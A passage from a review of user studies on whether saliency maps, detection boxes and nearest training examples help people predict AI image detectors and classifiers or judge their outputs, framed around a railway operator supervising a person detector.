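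Operators also form their own opinion of a detector from the misses they see. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) examined such judgements in three experiments with 33 laypeople each. The participants watched 48 sequences of ten images with people near railway tracks. Müller placed red ellipses by hand to mark the people that an AI had supposedly detected. The participants then rated how well the AI had performed on a scale from 0 to 100.

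In the first experiment, the average rating was 95.0 when the ellipses marked everyone, 66.2 when the AI missed someone who was hard to see, such as a person who was small or partly hidden, and 53.9 when it missed someone in plain sight. Participants therefore gave much lower ratings even when the miss was excusable. In the second experiment, they rated false alarms 78.8 and hard-to-see misses 65.3. However, they rated the two kinds of error similarly when the errors involved people or objects well away from the train and outside its path.

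The missed person's position had the strongest effect, as the ratings for hard-to-see misses in the first experiment show:

| | Less than 40 m from the train | 40 to 80 m | More than 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path | 36.3 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
| Outside its path | 68.6 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

An instruction video had told the participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it couldn't judge danger. They still rated it partly on whether the train might hit someone. That risk affects how serious a miss is, but it doesn't measure how well the detector works. If the detector misses a crouching worker 20 metres from the track, it may also miss one who is crouching on the rails, so an operator who forgives the harmless miss could trust it too much.

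The sequences didn't vary each factor separately. People who were hard to see also tended to be far away, so the milder ratings for these misses may partly reflect lower danger. Railway professionals might also judge differently from laypeople. Before rating each sequence, participants saw the original images next to the marked ones, so they could easily notice whom the detector had missed. The experiments therefore measured how people judge a miss they have seen, not whether an operator would notice one during a shift or predict the next.

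## Do saliency maps help people predict a detector?

Predicting a detector's miss is harder than judging one after seeing it. If saliency maps teach people what a detector responds to, people should get better at predicting its output on new images, and a simulation test measures whether they do. The papers that introduced saliency maps for detectors mostly tested something simpler, which was which map people thought looked better.

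### Which map looks better

Petsiuk and colleagues made D-RISE maps for YOLOv3 (55.3% mean average precision on COCO) and the smaller YOLOv3-Tiny (33.1%). They used 242 objects that both detectors had found, so that people couldn't tell from the boxes which detector was stronger. Thirty-two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared the two maps for each object, randomly labelled "Robot 1" and "Robot 2", and chose the more reasonable one. Of the answers, five per object, 50.2% favoured the stronger detector's map and 27.4% favoured the weaker detector's.

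Zhao and Chan repeated this test with ODAM, using 120 objects and two versions of FCOS that were closer in accuracy (42.3% and 36.6%). The preference for the better detector's maps was also weaker, at 38.2% against 28.6% for the other's.

These results suggest that the maps contain some information about the detector, since mere outlines of the photograph would look the same for both.

But preference measures how plausible a map looks, and people can prefer a map without learning anything from it. Both tests also used correct detections, but operators are more likely to consult a map when they suspect an error.

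In another test, Zhao and Chan had 40 people rank the maps from four methods by how reasonably they explained a correct detection. ODAM came first in 53.8% of the rankings, D-RISE in 35.1%, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) in 7.3% and Grad-CAM in 3.9%. This order almost exactly matches that of the methods' insertion scores, but people don't always prefer the more faithful map.

In the study by Padmanabhan and colleagues for their DExT toolkit, for example, participants preferred the maps from guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad, a method that later did badly in the random-weights test on Faster R-CNN. Participants also compared four ways of showing the maps for several detections in one picture, and clearly preferred a polygon around the most important pixels of each detection. Polygons are easier to read than overlapping heat maps, but they hide differences in importance among the pixels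 inside.

In one of Zhao and Chan's experiments, participants saw a crowd photograph with a saliency map and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each saliency method had 150 test images, divided among ten participants. Someone who didn't know which method had produced each map checked whether each box marked the right person.

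| | Correct person | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.2% | 1.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.8% | 1.5 |
| D-RISE | 60.7% | 2.4 |
| ODAM | 94.0% | 4.6 |
| ODAM, detector trained to separate neighbours | 94.7% | 4.8 |

This shows that people can tell which detection an ODAM map belongs to, even in a crowd. However, an operator already sees the box, and a method that coloured in the whole box would do very well on this test without explaining the detection.

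### Predicting a detector's errors

In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a detector will do. They recruited 68 people aged 18 to 30 at a university. The detector was YOLOv5s, a small, fast member of the YOLO family, and the photographs came from CODA, a collection of unusual objects and situations in real driving scenes. On the chosen photographs, the detector made about as many errors as hits (vehicles it found), and the errors were split about evenly between misses and false alarms.

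The experiment had five steps.

1. Participants marked all the cars, buses and trucks in the photographs themselves.
2. In the first prediction test, they saw photographs with a box around every real vehicle and clicked on the vehicles they expected the detector to find. They also clicked on anything else they expected it to mistake for a vehicle.
3. In the second test, they saw a vehicle that the detector had found, followed by the same picture with a block of random colours over part of the vehicle. They judged whether the block would change the detector's output. It was a quarter of the width of the vehicle's box and a fifth of its height.
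4. In the training phase, they studied 32 other photographs with the hits marked in green, the misses in blue and the false alarms in red. One group could also switch to a view with maps from the gradient method FullGrad-CAM++.
5. Both groups repeated the two prediction tests on new photographs, without maps.

The table shows what changed after training. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Partial η² measures the size of the change as the variation it explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The last column gives the result of testing whether the change differed between the groups with and without maps.

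| | After training | p-value | Partial η² | p-value for the effect of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms guessed | Higher | < 0.001 | 0.308 | 0.288 |
| Share of real false alarms predicted | Higher | < 0.001 | 0.181 | 0.845 |
| Telling hits from misses (d′) | No clear change | 0.244 | 0.020 | 0.533 |
| Predicting the effect of the block | Better | 0.009 | 0.098 | 0.713 |
| Match with the detector's actual recall | No clear change | 0.439 | 0.009 | 0.798 |
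| Match with the detector's actual precision | No clear change | 0.375 | 0.013 | 0.158 |

The maps made no clear difference to any of these measures. Both groups got better at predicting false alarms and the effect of the block, but neither got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss, the ability that matters most in the case of the crouching track worker. The maps showed little about misses because they usually explain only what the detector reported.

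The last two rows concern the detector's overall performance. Recall is the share of real vehicles that it finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real vehicles. Qi and colleagues used the participants' predictions to calculate both for each photograph. Before training, participants tended to expect the detector to perform much as they had when marking the vehicles themselves. After training, their predictions were less similar to their own performance (p = 0.011 for recall and p < 0.001 for precision) but no closer to the detector's, so they had learned that the detector differs from them but not how.

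The improvement on false alarms may also be smaller than it looks. The measure is the share of the detector's false alarms that a participant predicted, with no penalty for wrong guesses. For example, if the photographs contain 20 false alarms, a participant might guess ten before training and get two right, then guess 20 after training and get four right. Her score would double from 10% to 20%, but still only one guess in five would be correct. Participants did guess more false alarms after training, so part of the gain could come from a greater willingness to guess.

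Practice could also explain some of the gains, since everyone took the tests twice and no group skipped the training. The evidence that seeing the outputs helped is therefore weaker than the evidence that adding maps to them made no difference.

### Why the maps added nothing

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that people already look at the features the detector uses, so the maps gave them no new information. The researchers tracked participants' eye movements throughout the experiment. During training, the two groups looked at similar parts of the pictures, although the group with maps did so slightly more consistently (p = 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance).

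They then turned the eye movements from the prediction tests into attention maps and used deletion scores to measure how faithful the maps were to the detector. The scores didn't differ significantly from those of the FullGrad-CAM++ maps in either test. Across photographs, the two sets of scores were correlated at 0.79 in the first test and 0.53 in the second.

This fits the finding by Liu, Zhang and colleagues that human attention maps for vehicles were often more faithful to detectors than gradient maps were. But the correlation doesn't show that people and the detector use the same features. Detections differ in how much of the image can be removed before they fail. Both maps would get low scores on the fragile detections and high scores on the robust ones, even if they highlighted different parts of the vehicles.

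The quality of the maps could be another reason. In Liu and colleagues' tests on YOLOv5s, blurring maps of this kind greatly improved their insertion score. More faithful maps might have shown the participants something they couldn't see for themselves.

The study could also have missed a small benefit. Qi and colleagues calculated that 34 participants were enough to detect a medium-sized difference between the groups' gains, but detecting a smaller one would require more people. The study, which Huawei funded, covers one detector, one map method and a short training phase with young adults. Operators who see thousands of outputs over several months might learn more, with or without maps.

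Participants saw maps only during training, so the experiment also didn't test whether a map helps someone judge the detection it explains. The train's operator would see a map for the signpost itself, but if she has to predict what the detector will do at the next post, her task is much like the participants'.

The railway could start operator training sessions with past frames in which the hits, misses and false alarms are marked. This takes less work than making saliency maps, and the maps gave no measurable advantage in the experiment. The sessions would need something more to teach operators which people the detector is likely to miss.

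### Predicting image classifiers

Saliency maps helped people slightly in predicting an image classifier's output in an earlier study. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues recruited 64 people with a technical background for an online experiment, reported in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). The classifier could assign several labels to a photograph, and participants predicted whether it would report a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. They received £8 plus 50p for each correct prediction.

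For each new photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones from the training set. The classifier had labelled six of these correctly, missed the animal in three and detected an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, made with a form of relevance propagation. As in Qi and colleagues' study, nobody saw maps for the test images themselves.

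Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). On 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct answer. Showing the classifier's scores made no significant difference.

The classifier was wrong on eight of the 14 photographs, so someone who predicted an error every time would have been right 57.1% of the time. That is better than the participants' average without maps and only slightly worse than the average with them. Participants expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

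They were therefore much better at predicting its correct outputs than its errors. Across all participants, they correctly predicted 79.4% of the correct detections of an animal, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures of 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. These are probably for only the participants who had maps, since they fit that group's overall result of 60.7%. If so, the maps helped people almost entirely with predicting errors. This would be encouraging for operators, but Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about individual types of output.

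The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed features that they thought the classifier was sensitive to. Of the features listed by people who saw maps, 83.9% were things a map could highlight, such as an animal's legs or outline, compared with 54.6% of those listed by people who did not. People without maps mentioned colour and background more often.

People can know that a classifier responds to legs without knowing what it will do when grass hides two of them, or how much the legs count compared with the tail. Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that a saliency map can't highlight properties of the whole image, such as low contrast, and may draw attention away from them. An operator who has learned from maps that a detector responds to heads might overlook the effect of poor light at a tunnel entrance.

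Qi and colleagues see a contrast between their result and this one, and attribute it to a difference between detectors and classifiers. This may be partly because a detector's box already shows roughly which part of the image an output refers to, so a map adds less to it than to a classifier's label. But the studies also used different map methods, tasks and participants. With a p-value of 0.045 in one study and no significant effect in the other, the contrast isn't strong evidence that maps work better for classifiers.

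In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the accuracy of a classifier, ResNet-50, from its saliency maps. The analysis covers 166 people, most with degrees in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from one of three methods. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of such photographs ResNet-50 would label correctly. They then predicted whether it would label each of six individual photographs correctly.

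| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for individual photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Participants with Grad-CAM maps estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. All these differences are small. There was no group without maps, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the methods helped. If the classifier labelled three quarters of the individual photographs correctly, someone who always answered "right" would have been wrong on only 25% of them.

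The method that helped people most didn't have the best automatic scores. Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven measures that Kares and colleagues computed, including deletion, where lower is better (0.069 against 0.127 for Grad-CAM). In the LIME group, people made worse estimates for the kinds of object whose maps had better insertion scores. With only 12 kinds of object, this could easily have another cause, such as some being harder to judge. Still, a developer can't assume that the map with the best deletion or insertion score will be the most useful to an operator.

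### Live heat maps and the feeling of understanding

A headset can show an operator the saliency map on the object itself. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with a YOLO detector and LayerCAM, another method that combines gradients with activations. The wearer chooses a class, such as "remote control", and red points appear on the parts of the room that contribute to the detector's score for that class. The map updates about four times a second as the wearer moves.

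In a first study, six people, nearly all with advanced knowledge of machine learning, explored the system and commented on it. Sixteen others, also with AI experience, then compared the system with heat maps on recorded photographs, viewed in the same headset. They had to inspect a detector that sometimes failed to recognise cans of beans or salt in a pantry.

| | Recorded photographs | Live heat maps | p-value |
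|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 3 people | 13 people | 0.021 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 6.19 | 8.02 | 0.001 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 0.312 |
| Trust | 3.72 | 3.59 | 0.497 |

Most participants preferred the live maps and rated them as more engaging, although they found them more work. People with more experience of augmented reality reported a lower workload, so some of the extra effort might disappear with practice. But an operator who is already watching several screens may have little attention to spare.

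Both versions showed heat maps, so Stanescu and colleagues didn't test whether a heat map is better than none. They also didn't test what the participants had learned about the detector. Several participants reported that they understood it better. This made some of them trust it more, while others trusted it less because they had discovered more of its faults. Losing trust in a faulty detector may be good, but only if people expect it to fail where it actually does.

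How well people think they understand a model can differ considerably from how well they predict it. After reading the instructions and working through two examples, 96.4% of the participants in Kares and colleagues' study agreed that they understood well how to use saliency maps to evaluate a classifier. They then made wrong predictions for 37% to 40% of the photographs. The accuracy of the estimates differed significantly between the three methods, but satisfaction and trust didn't. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, the maps slightly improved people's predictions but had no effect on their confidence.

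Qi and colleagues suspect that their participants had an illusion of understanding. They cite earlier work in which people who saw explanations of individual outputs overestimated how well they understood the system as a whole. They didn't ask their own participants to judge how well they understood the detector, so their experiment can't confirm this.

One participant in Stanescu and colleagues' study concluded from the heat maps that the detector recognised salt mainly by its round container, because every round object in the pantry had some red points on it. This is plausible, but the points alone don't prove it. The participant could have tested the idea by holding up an empty round tin, predicting whether the detector would call it salt, and checking the output. The railway could test its operators similarly by showing them recorded frames and asking which people the detector will report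 before showing them the boxes.

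## Do saliency maps improve inspection decisions?

Operators rarely have to predict a detector's output, because it is already on the screen. They have to decide whether to act on it, and a saliency map might help with that even if they learn little about the detector from it. Researchers have tested this mostly with visual inspection, in which people look for defects in products or signs of disease in medical images. Unlike detectors, the systems in the experiments below gave a single result for the whole image, and the map showed people where to look.

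### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The workers, who averaged 13.8 years of experience, inspected photographs of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. They had 35 minutes and could compare every board with a picture of a faultless one.

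A program gave each board a score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Senoner and colleagues randomly chose 26 workers to see a heat map as well, while the other 22 saw only the score. The program compared each photograph with photographs of faultless boards, and the heat map marked the places where they differed. It therefore worked differently from a Grad-CAM or D-RISE map.

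The second experiment used a real convolutional network, the image classifier DenseNet121, with heat maps from Grad-CAM. In an online test, 113 radiologists from the United States judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. As in the factory experiment, the participants had 35 minutes. All saw a score like the one used there, and 52 also saw the heat maps.

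The table shows group averages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items that people found and the share of faultless items that they passed, so the many faultless items don't dominate the result. The d′ and c values in the last two rows are calculated from the group averages. A higher d′ means that people were better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to accept outputs.

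| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |
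| d′ | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| c | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

In the factory, the heat maps improved every measure of accuracy without slowing anyone down. Senoner and colleagues report that the median error rate fell five-fold. The average fell less, about three-fold, from 11.4% to 3.7%, probably because a few workers with heat maps did much worse than the rest.

Most of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer correct scores. The program scored 195 of the 200 boards correctly. A typical worker without heat maps overruled about 13 of these scores, and a typical worker with them overruled about three. Rejecting every board with a score below 90 would have given a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. The workers without heat maps did worse than this, while 19 of the 26 workers with heat maps did better.

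There is less evidence on wrong scores, which matter more to an operator facing an anomaly, because the program made only five mistakes. It passed two defective boards and flagged three faultless ones. The percentages in the table mean that participants accepted a wrong score in 15 of 110 decisions without heat maps and in four of 130 with them. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but all these decisions concern the same five boards, and five others might have been harder to judge.

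The radiologists' results look different. They found the same share of lesions with and without heat maps, so the whole gain came from healthy patients. The averages imply that they reported a lesion in about 32% of the healthy X-rays without heat maps and 23% with them. The radiologists followed the classifier more often when it was right but overruled it less often when it was wrong, although Senoner and colleagues don't report whether the second difference is significant. Senoner and colleagues credit heat maps with helping experts overrule wrong outputs, but this was true only in the factory. The radiologists' d′ barely rose, while c moved clearly towards acceptance. These values are rough because this classifier was also wrong on only five images.

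Accepting more outputs improved the radiologists' accuracy because the classifier was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. It might not have helped on images where the classifier failed more often. The mix of images was also unusual, since about one in seven showed a lesion, whereas lung nodules appear in roughly one in 500 ordinary chest X-rays.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without help from the program, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heat map. People overruled 65.8% of wrong scores when they saw the score alone and 79.1% when they also saw the heat map. They gained almost as much from the heat maps as the factory workers did, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on expertise, at least when people can compare the board with a picture of a faultless one.

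### Misplaced boxes in a chocolate factory

A heat map that marks the wrong place can do harm even when the verdict is correct. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) showed this in two simulated inspection experiments, each with 30 volunteers from a university pool.

The participants looked at photographs of a mould with 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each photograph, a message told them that an AI system had judged the chocolate "faulty" or "okay", but these verdicts were simulated. In one part of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Müller and colleagues set the verdicts and box positions themselves to control how often each kind of error occurred.

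The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some of them obvious, such as air bubbles. The second used only fractures, the hardest kind to see, with the same lighting for all the bars. The table shows how often participants judged the mould wrongly.

| Mould, verdict and box | Share of moulds | Exp. 1, verdict only | Exp. 1, with boxes | Exp. 2, verdict only | Exp. 2, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
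| Fault, "faulty", box on the fault | 47% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault, "faulty", box on an intact bar | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault, "okay", no box | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, "okay", no box | 23% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, "faulty", box on an intact bar | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| All moulds | 100% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

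Overall, the boxes reduced errors and shortened the average response time, from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds in the first experiment and from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds in the second. Participants in the second experiment made almost no errors when the box was on the fault, but they were wrong more than half of the time when the verdict was correct and the box was on an intact bar. The boxes made no significant difference to the error rates in the other three rows.

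With the misplaced boxes, participants under-relied on the system, rejecting correct outputs. They took the explanation seriously, so they checked the box, saw intact chocolate and concluded that the verdict "faulty" was wrong, although it was right every time.

Müller and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements to find out what they looked at before answering. When the box was misplaced in the second experiment, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had only the verdict. They looked at the actual fault in 53.6% of these trials instead of 74.9%. The first experiment showed the same pattern: participants searched for 0.7 instead of 1.2 seconds and looked at the fault in 75.5% instead of 85.8% of trials. The total response time didn't change significantly, because participants spent the saved search time looking at the box.

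Few participants stopped searching outside the box altogether. The time they spent on the rest of the mould varied gradually from person to person, so the averages can't be explained by a small group who ignored everything outside the box.

When the mould had no fault, the shorter search didn't lead to more errors, because there was nothing else to find. After a false alarm, participants in the second experiment searched the rest of the mould for 2.1 seconds instead of 3.9 and answered a second sooner. But a person who sees an intact bar inside a red box can't tell whether the AI system has raised a false alarm or marked the wrong place on a faulty mould.

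In the second experiment, a correct box lowered the error rate by 30.8 percentage points, and a misplaced one raised it by 24.8. Among faulty moulds with the verdict "faulty", boxes would therefore do more harm than good if more than about 55% of them were misplaced. This assumes that people would keep using the boxes in the same way, but they would probably start to ignore boxes that were wrong so often.

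### Maps as visual cues

Psychologists have studied this effect for at least three decades as visual cueing, in which a mark on an image shows people where to look for a target. Müller and colleagues, who summarise this research, report that correct cues usually help people find targets, while misplaced cues often make them overlook targets elsewhere, which researchers call attentional tunnelling. In one mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that women with cancer did not have it. Other studies found similar effects in luggage screening, keyhole surgery and the search for military targets in natural terrain.

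The conditions that make a correct cue more helpful also tend to make a wrong one more harmful. People rely more on cues that are usually right, and on cues for targets that are hard to see. In the chocolate experiments, both the benefit of correct boxes and the harm from misplaced ones were more than twice as large with the faint fractures as with the mixed faults. In radiological images, complete circles around suspected tumours helped people find tumours inside the circle more than dashed circles did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it.

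Skill can reverse the effect. Cues in mammograms helped less able readers but made the most able ones worse.

Cueing explains why the circuit-board and chocolate results can both be true. In both tasks, the map points to a place that people can check themselves, so they don't have to search the whole image. The outcome depends on whether the map points to the right place. The experiments also differed in several other ways.

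| | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 factory workers | 113 radiologists | 60 volunteers, mostly young |
| Images with a defect or lesion | 14% | 14% | 67% |
| Correct verdicts | 97.5% | 90% | 80% |
| Map on the defect when the verdict was rightly "defective" | Not reported | Not reported | 82% |
| Time allowed per image | 10.5 s on average | 42 s on average | 5 s at most |

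The untrained people on Mechanical Turk gained about as much from the heat maps as the factory workers did, so expertise probably isn't the main reason for the different results. The accuracy of the verdicts doesn't explain the harm either, because the harm occurred on moulds where the verdict was correct.

The time limit may have contributed. The factory workers and radiologists used only a fraction of the time they had, while people in the second chocolate experiment needed 3.4 of their five seconds even without boxes. With more time, some of them might have kept searching after finding an intact bar in the box. But when the box was misplaced, they answered in 2.9 seconds on average, so most of them stopped before the limit.

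The accuracy of the map seems to matter most, but Senoner and colleagues didn't measure how often their heat maps marked the actual defect. In the factory they probably did so most of the time, because the maps mark differences from a faultless board and a missing component is such a difference. There is no similar reason to expect Grad-CAM to mark a lung lesion. Even in the factory, a few misplaced maps could have caused errors that don't show in the average. The experiments therefore don't contradict each other, but only the chocolate experiments separate accurate maps from inaccurate ones.

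How easily people can check the marked place also matters. Earlier cueing studies often found that false alarms did the most damage, because people accepted a marked object that only resembled the target. In luggage X-rays, for example, harmless organic material can look like explosives. Intact chocolate bars look alike, so participants rarely mistook one for a faulty bar. Circuit board inspectors can resolve most doubts by checking the reference picture, which may be why workers with heat maps overruled nearly all of the program's mistakes. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient without the lesion, and a bright patch on the heat map may itself make the shadow under it look suspicious.

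Maps are likely to help less with an object detector, because the detector already draws boxes like those that served as explanations in the chocolate experiments. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues found that maps added nothing to training in which the detector's boxes were visible. Senoner and colleagues didn't compare their heat maps with an arrow pointing to the same place, so the location alone may have helped their workers, without any insight into the program.

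A detector's boxes, however, could cause the same harm. Suppose the detector draws a box around the signpost while the track worker is crouching thirty metres further on in the same frame. The operator looks at the signpost, sees that it isn't a person and may release the train without searching the rest of the image. She is then in the same position as the participants who found an intact bar in the red box.

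### Judging the AI and judging the image

Results in the wider literature are as mixed as those from the inspection tasks. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies that measured how saliency maps affect what people do, leaving aside studies of how much people like or trust the maps. Of these, 47 compared the maps with a condition without explanations:

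- 55.3% (26 studies) found some benefit;
- 70.2% (33 studies) found no effect on some measure or in some condition;
- 29.8% (14 studies) found some cost.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study could report several outcomes. A study that found a benefit for correct outputs, harm for wrong ones and no effect on response time counts in all three groups. The figures also don't measure the size of the effects, so they don't mean that a new map has a 55% chance of helping.

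At least 61.8% of the 68 studies tested laypeople, and only 8.8% tested experts in the subject of the images. Only about half reported statistical tests of people's performance. People often did no better with well-placed maps than with distorted ones. When they estimated the age of faces, for instance, they were equally accurate with either kind, perhaps because they already knew where to look but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles.

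Müller attributes much of the variation to what people had to judge. Maps helped more often when people judged the AI than when they judged an image with the AI as an adviser. Judging the AI meant, for example, predicting its output or working out whether it relied on an irrelevant cue, and maps helped especially when people were looking for a bias. When people judged images, for example by naming a bird or diagnosing a disease, maps rarely made them better at classifying, whether the images were easy or hard.

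The two kinds of task also differ in when the maps help. In studies where people judged the AI, the maps helped mostly when its output was wrong. People tend to assume that images they find easy are easy for the AI too. They learn otherwise when a classifier calls a dog a wolf and the map highlights snow in the background. When the classifier is right and the map highlights the dog's head, the map only confirms what they expected.

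In the studies Müller reviewed, maps helped people judge an image only when the model's output was correct. A map then draws attention to the features that decide the answer, as a correct box does on a chocolate mould. When the output is wrong, the map draws attention to irrelevant features or makes them look like evidence. In one of these studies, maps helped physicians diagnose more accurately when disease was present but also led them to find disease in healthy patients. By contrast, the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study reported fewer lesions in healthy patients when they had maps. Their results still fit Müller's pattern in one respect, because they made better use of the classifier's correct outputs but not of its wrong ones.

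The factory workers are an exception, because heat maps helped them even when the program's score was wrong. Three of the program's five mistakes were false alarms, where the worker could look at the marked place and see that it matched the reference picture. A map can evidently help people reject a wrong output about the image if the marked place is easy to check.

Even when people are judging the AI, saliency maps don't expose every wrong output. If a classifier confuses two similar species of fox, the map will highlight the fox's face whether the label is right or wrong. Several studies found that maps gave no benefit for mistakes of this kind. The maps in those studies showed which parts of the image the classifier used, but the mistake lay in how it got from those parts to a label.

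The review covers few tasks like those in the factories. Müller left out simulated systems, which excludes the chocolate experiments, and searched the literature in February 2024, before Senoner and colleagues published their results. Müller also had to exclude the studies in which people searched for targets, because they compared people who had both the AI and the maps with people who had neither, so any benefit could have come from the AI alone. But cueing research suggests that the benefits would be largest in these search tasks.

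When a railway operator decides whether to release a train, she has to judge from the image whether someone is on the line, and a saliency map that highlights a signpost's plate can't show her that. The same map, if it is faithful, could help her predict whether the next signpost will also trigger the detector.

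## Do training examples improve decisions?

A saliency map of the false alarm only gives the operator another view of the signpost. Training examples let her compare the signpost with other images, such as photographs of people that resemble it. The experiments below tested whether such comparisons help, but all used image classifiers rather than detectors.

Early work measured opinions more than decisions. Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a neural network guesses what people are drawing. When the network failed, some users saw other people's drawings of the intended object, and others saw drawings of easily confused objects. Users who saw drawings of the intended object felt that they understood the network better and thought it more capable. Drawings of easily confused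 objects didn't always improve opinions, possibly because they exposed the network's limitations. An operator would want to know those limitations, and a higher opinion of the network after it fails isn't clearly an improvement.

### Nearest images against saliency maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, directly compared saliency maps with training examples. They recruited 320 people online. About half worked with everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the rest with 120 dog breeds. Each person saw 30 photographs with the label and confidence score from ResNet-34, a convolutional classifier, and decided whether each label was right. One group saw only this information, while the others also saw either a saliency map or the three nearest training images from the class ResNet-34 had chosen.

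A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes on adversarial images, which are photographs with small changes computed to make a classifier fail. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether a label was right.

| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
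| Salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of the image that gives the label the highest score. The salient-object map comes from a separate network that marks the most noticeable object and doesn't use the classifier, ResNet-34. People did about as well with this map as with Grad-CAM, so the information about the classifier in Grad-CAM's maps doesn't seem to have helped them.

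On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the nearest images than with Grad-CAM or the salient-object maps, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report a significant advantage over confidence alone. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with the nearest images than with confidence alone, and the difference between the nearest images and Grad-CAM wasn't significant. None of the groups did well on dogs, since someone who rejected every label would have been right 66.7% of the time.

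Before each question, all participants also saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The experiment therefore compared the nearest examples with random ones more than it compared having examples with having none, which may have reduced the measured benefit.

Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw the nearest images judged 76.67% of the labels correctly, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps judged 68.00% correctly. The groups are tiny, but the result suggests that even people familiar with saliency maps do better with examples.

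The correlation between people's accuracy and three common measures of how closely a saliency map matched the object's position was never above 0.22, and in most cases it was close to zero.

### Why the order reversed on dogs

The nearest images always illustrate the label that the classifier has chosen, even when that label is wrong, so they can expose a mistake only if people see that the new photograph doesn't fit. When ResNet-34 labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the nearest images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. It also confused two similar breeds of dog, and there the nearest images showed dogs almost identical to the one in the photograph. Most people took the resemblance as confirmation that the label was correct.

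The acceptance rates on the unaltered photographs show the difference. d′ measures discrimination, and a more negative c means readier acceptance. The values of both are approximate because they come from group averages.

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence alone | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | −0.39 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | −0.50 |
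| ImageNet, nearest images | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | −0.45 |
| Dogs, confidence alone | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Dogs, nearest images | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

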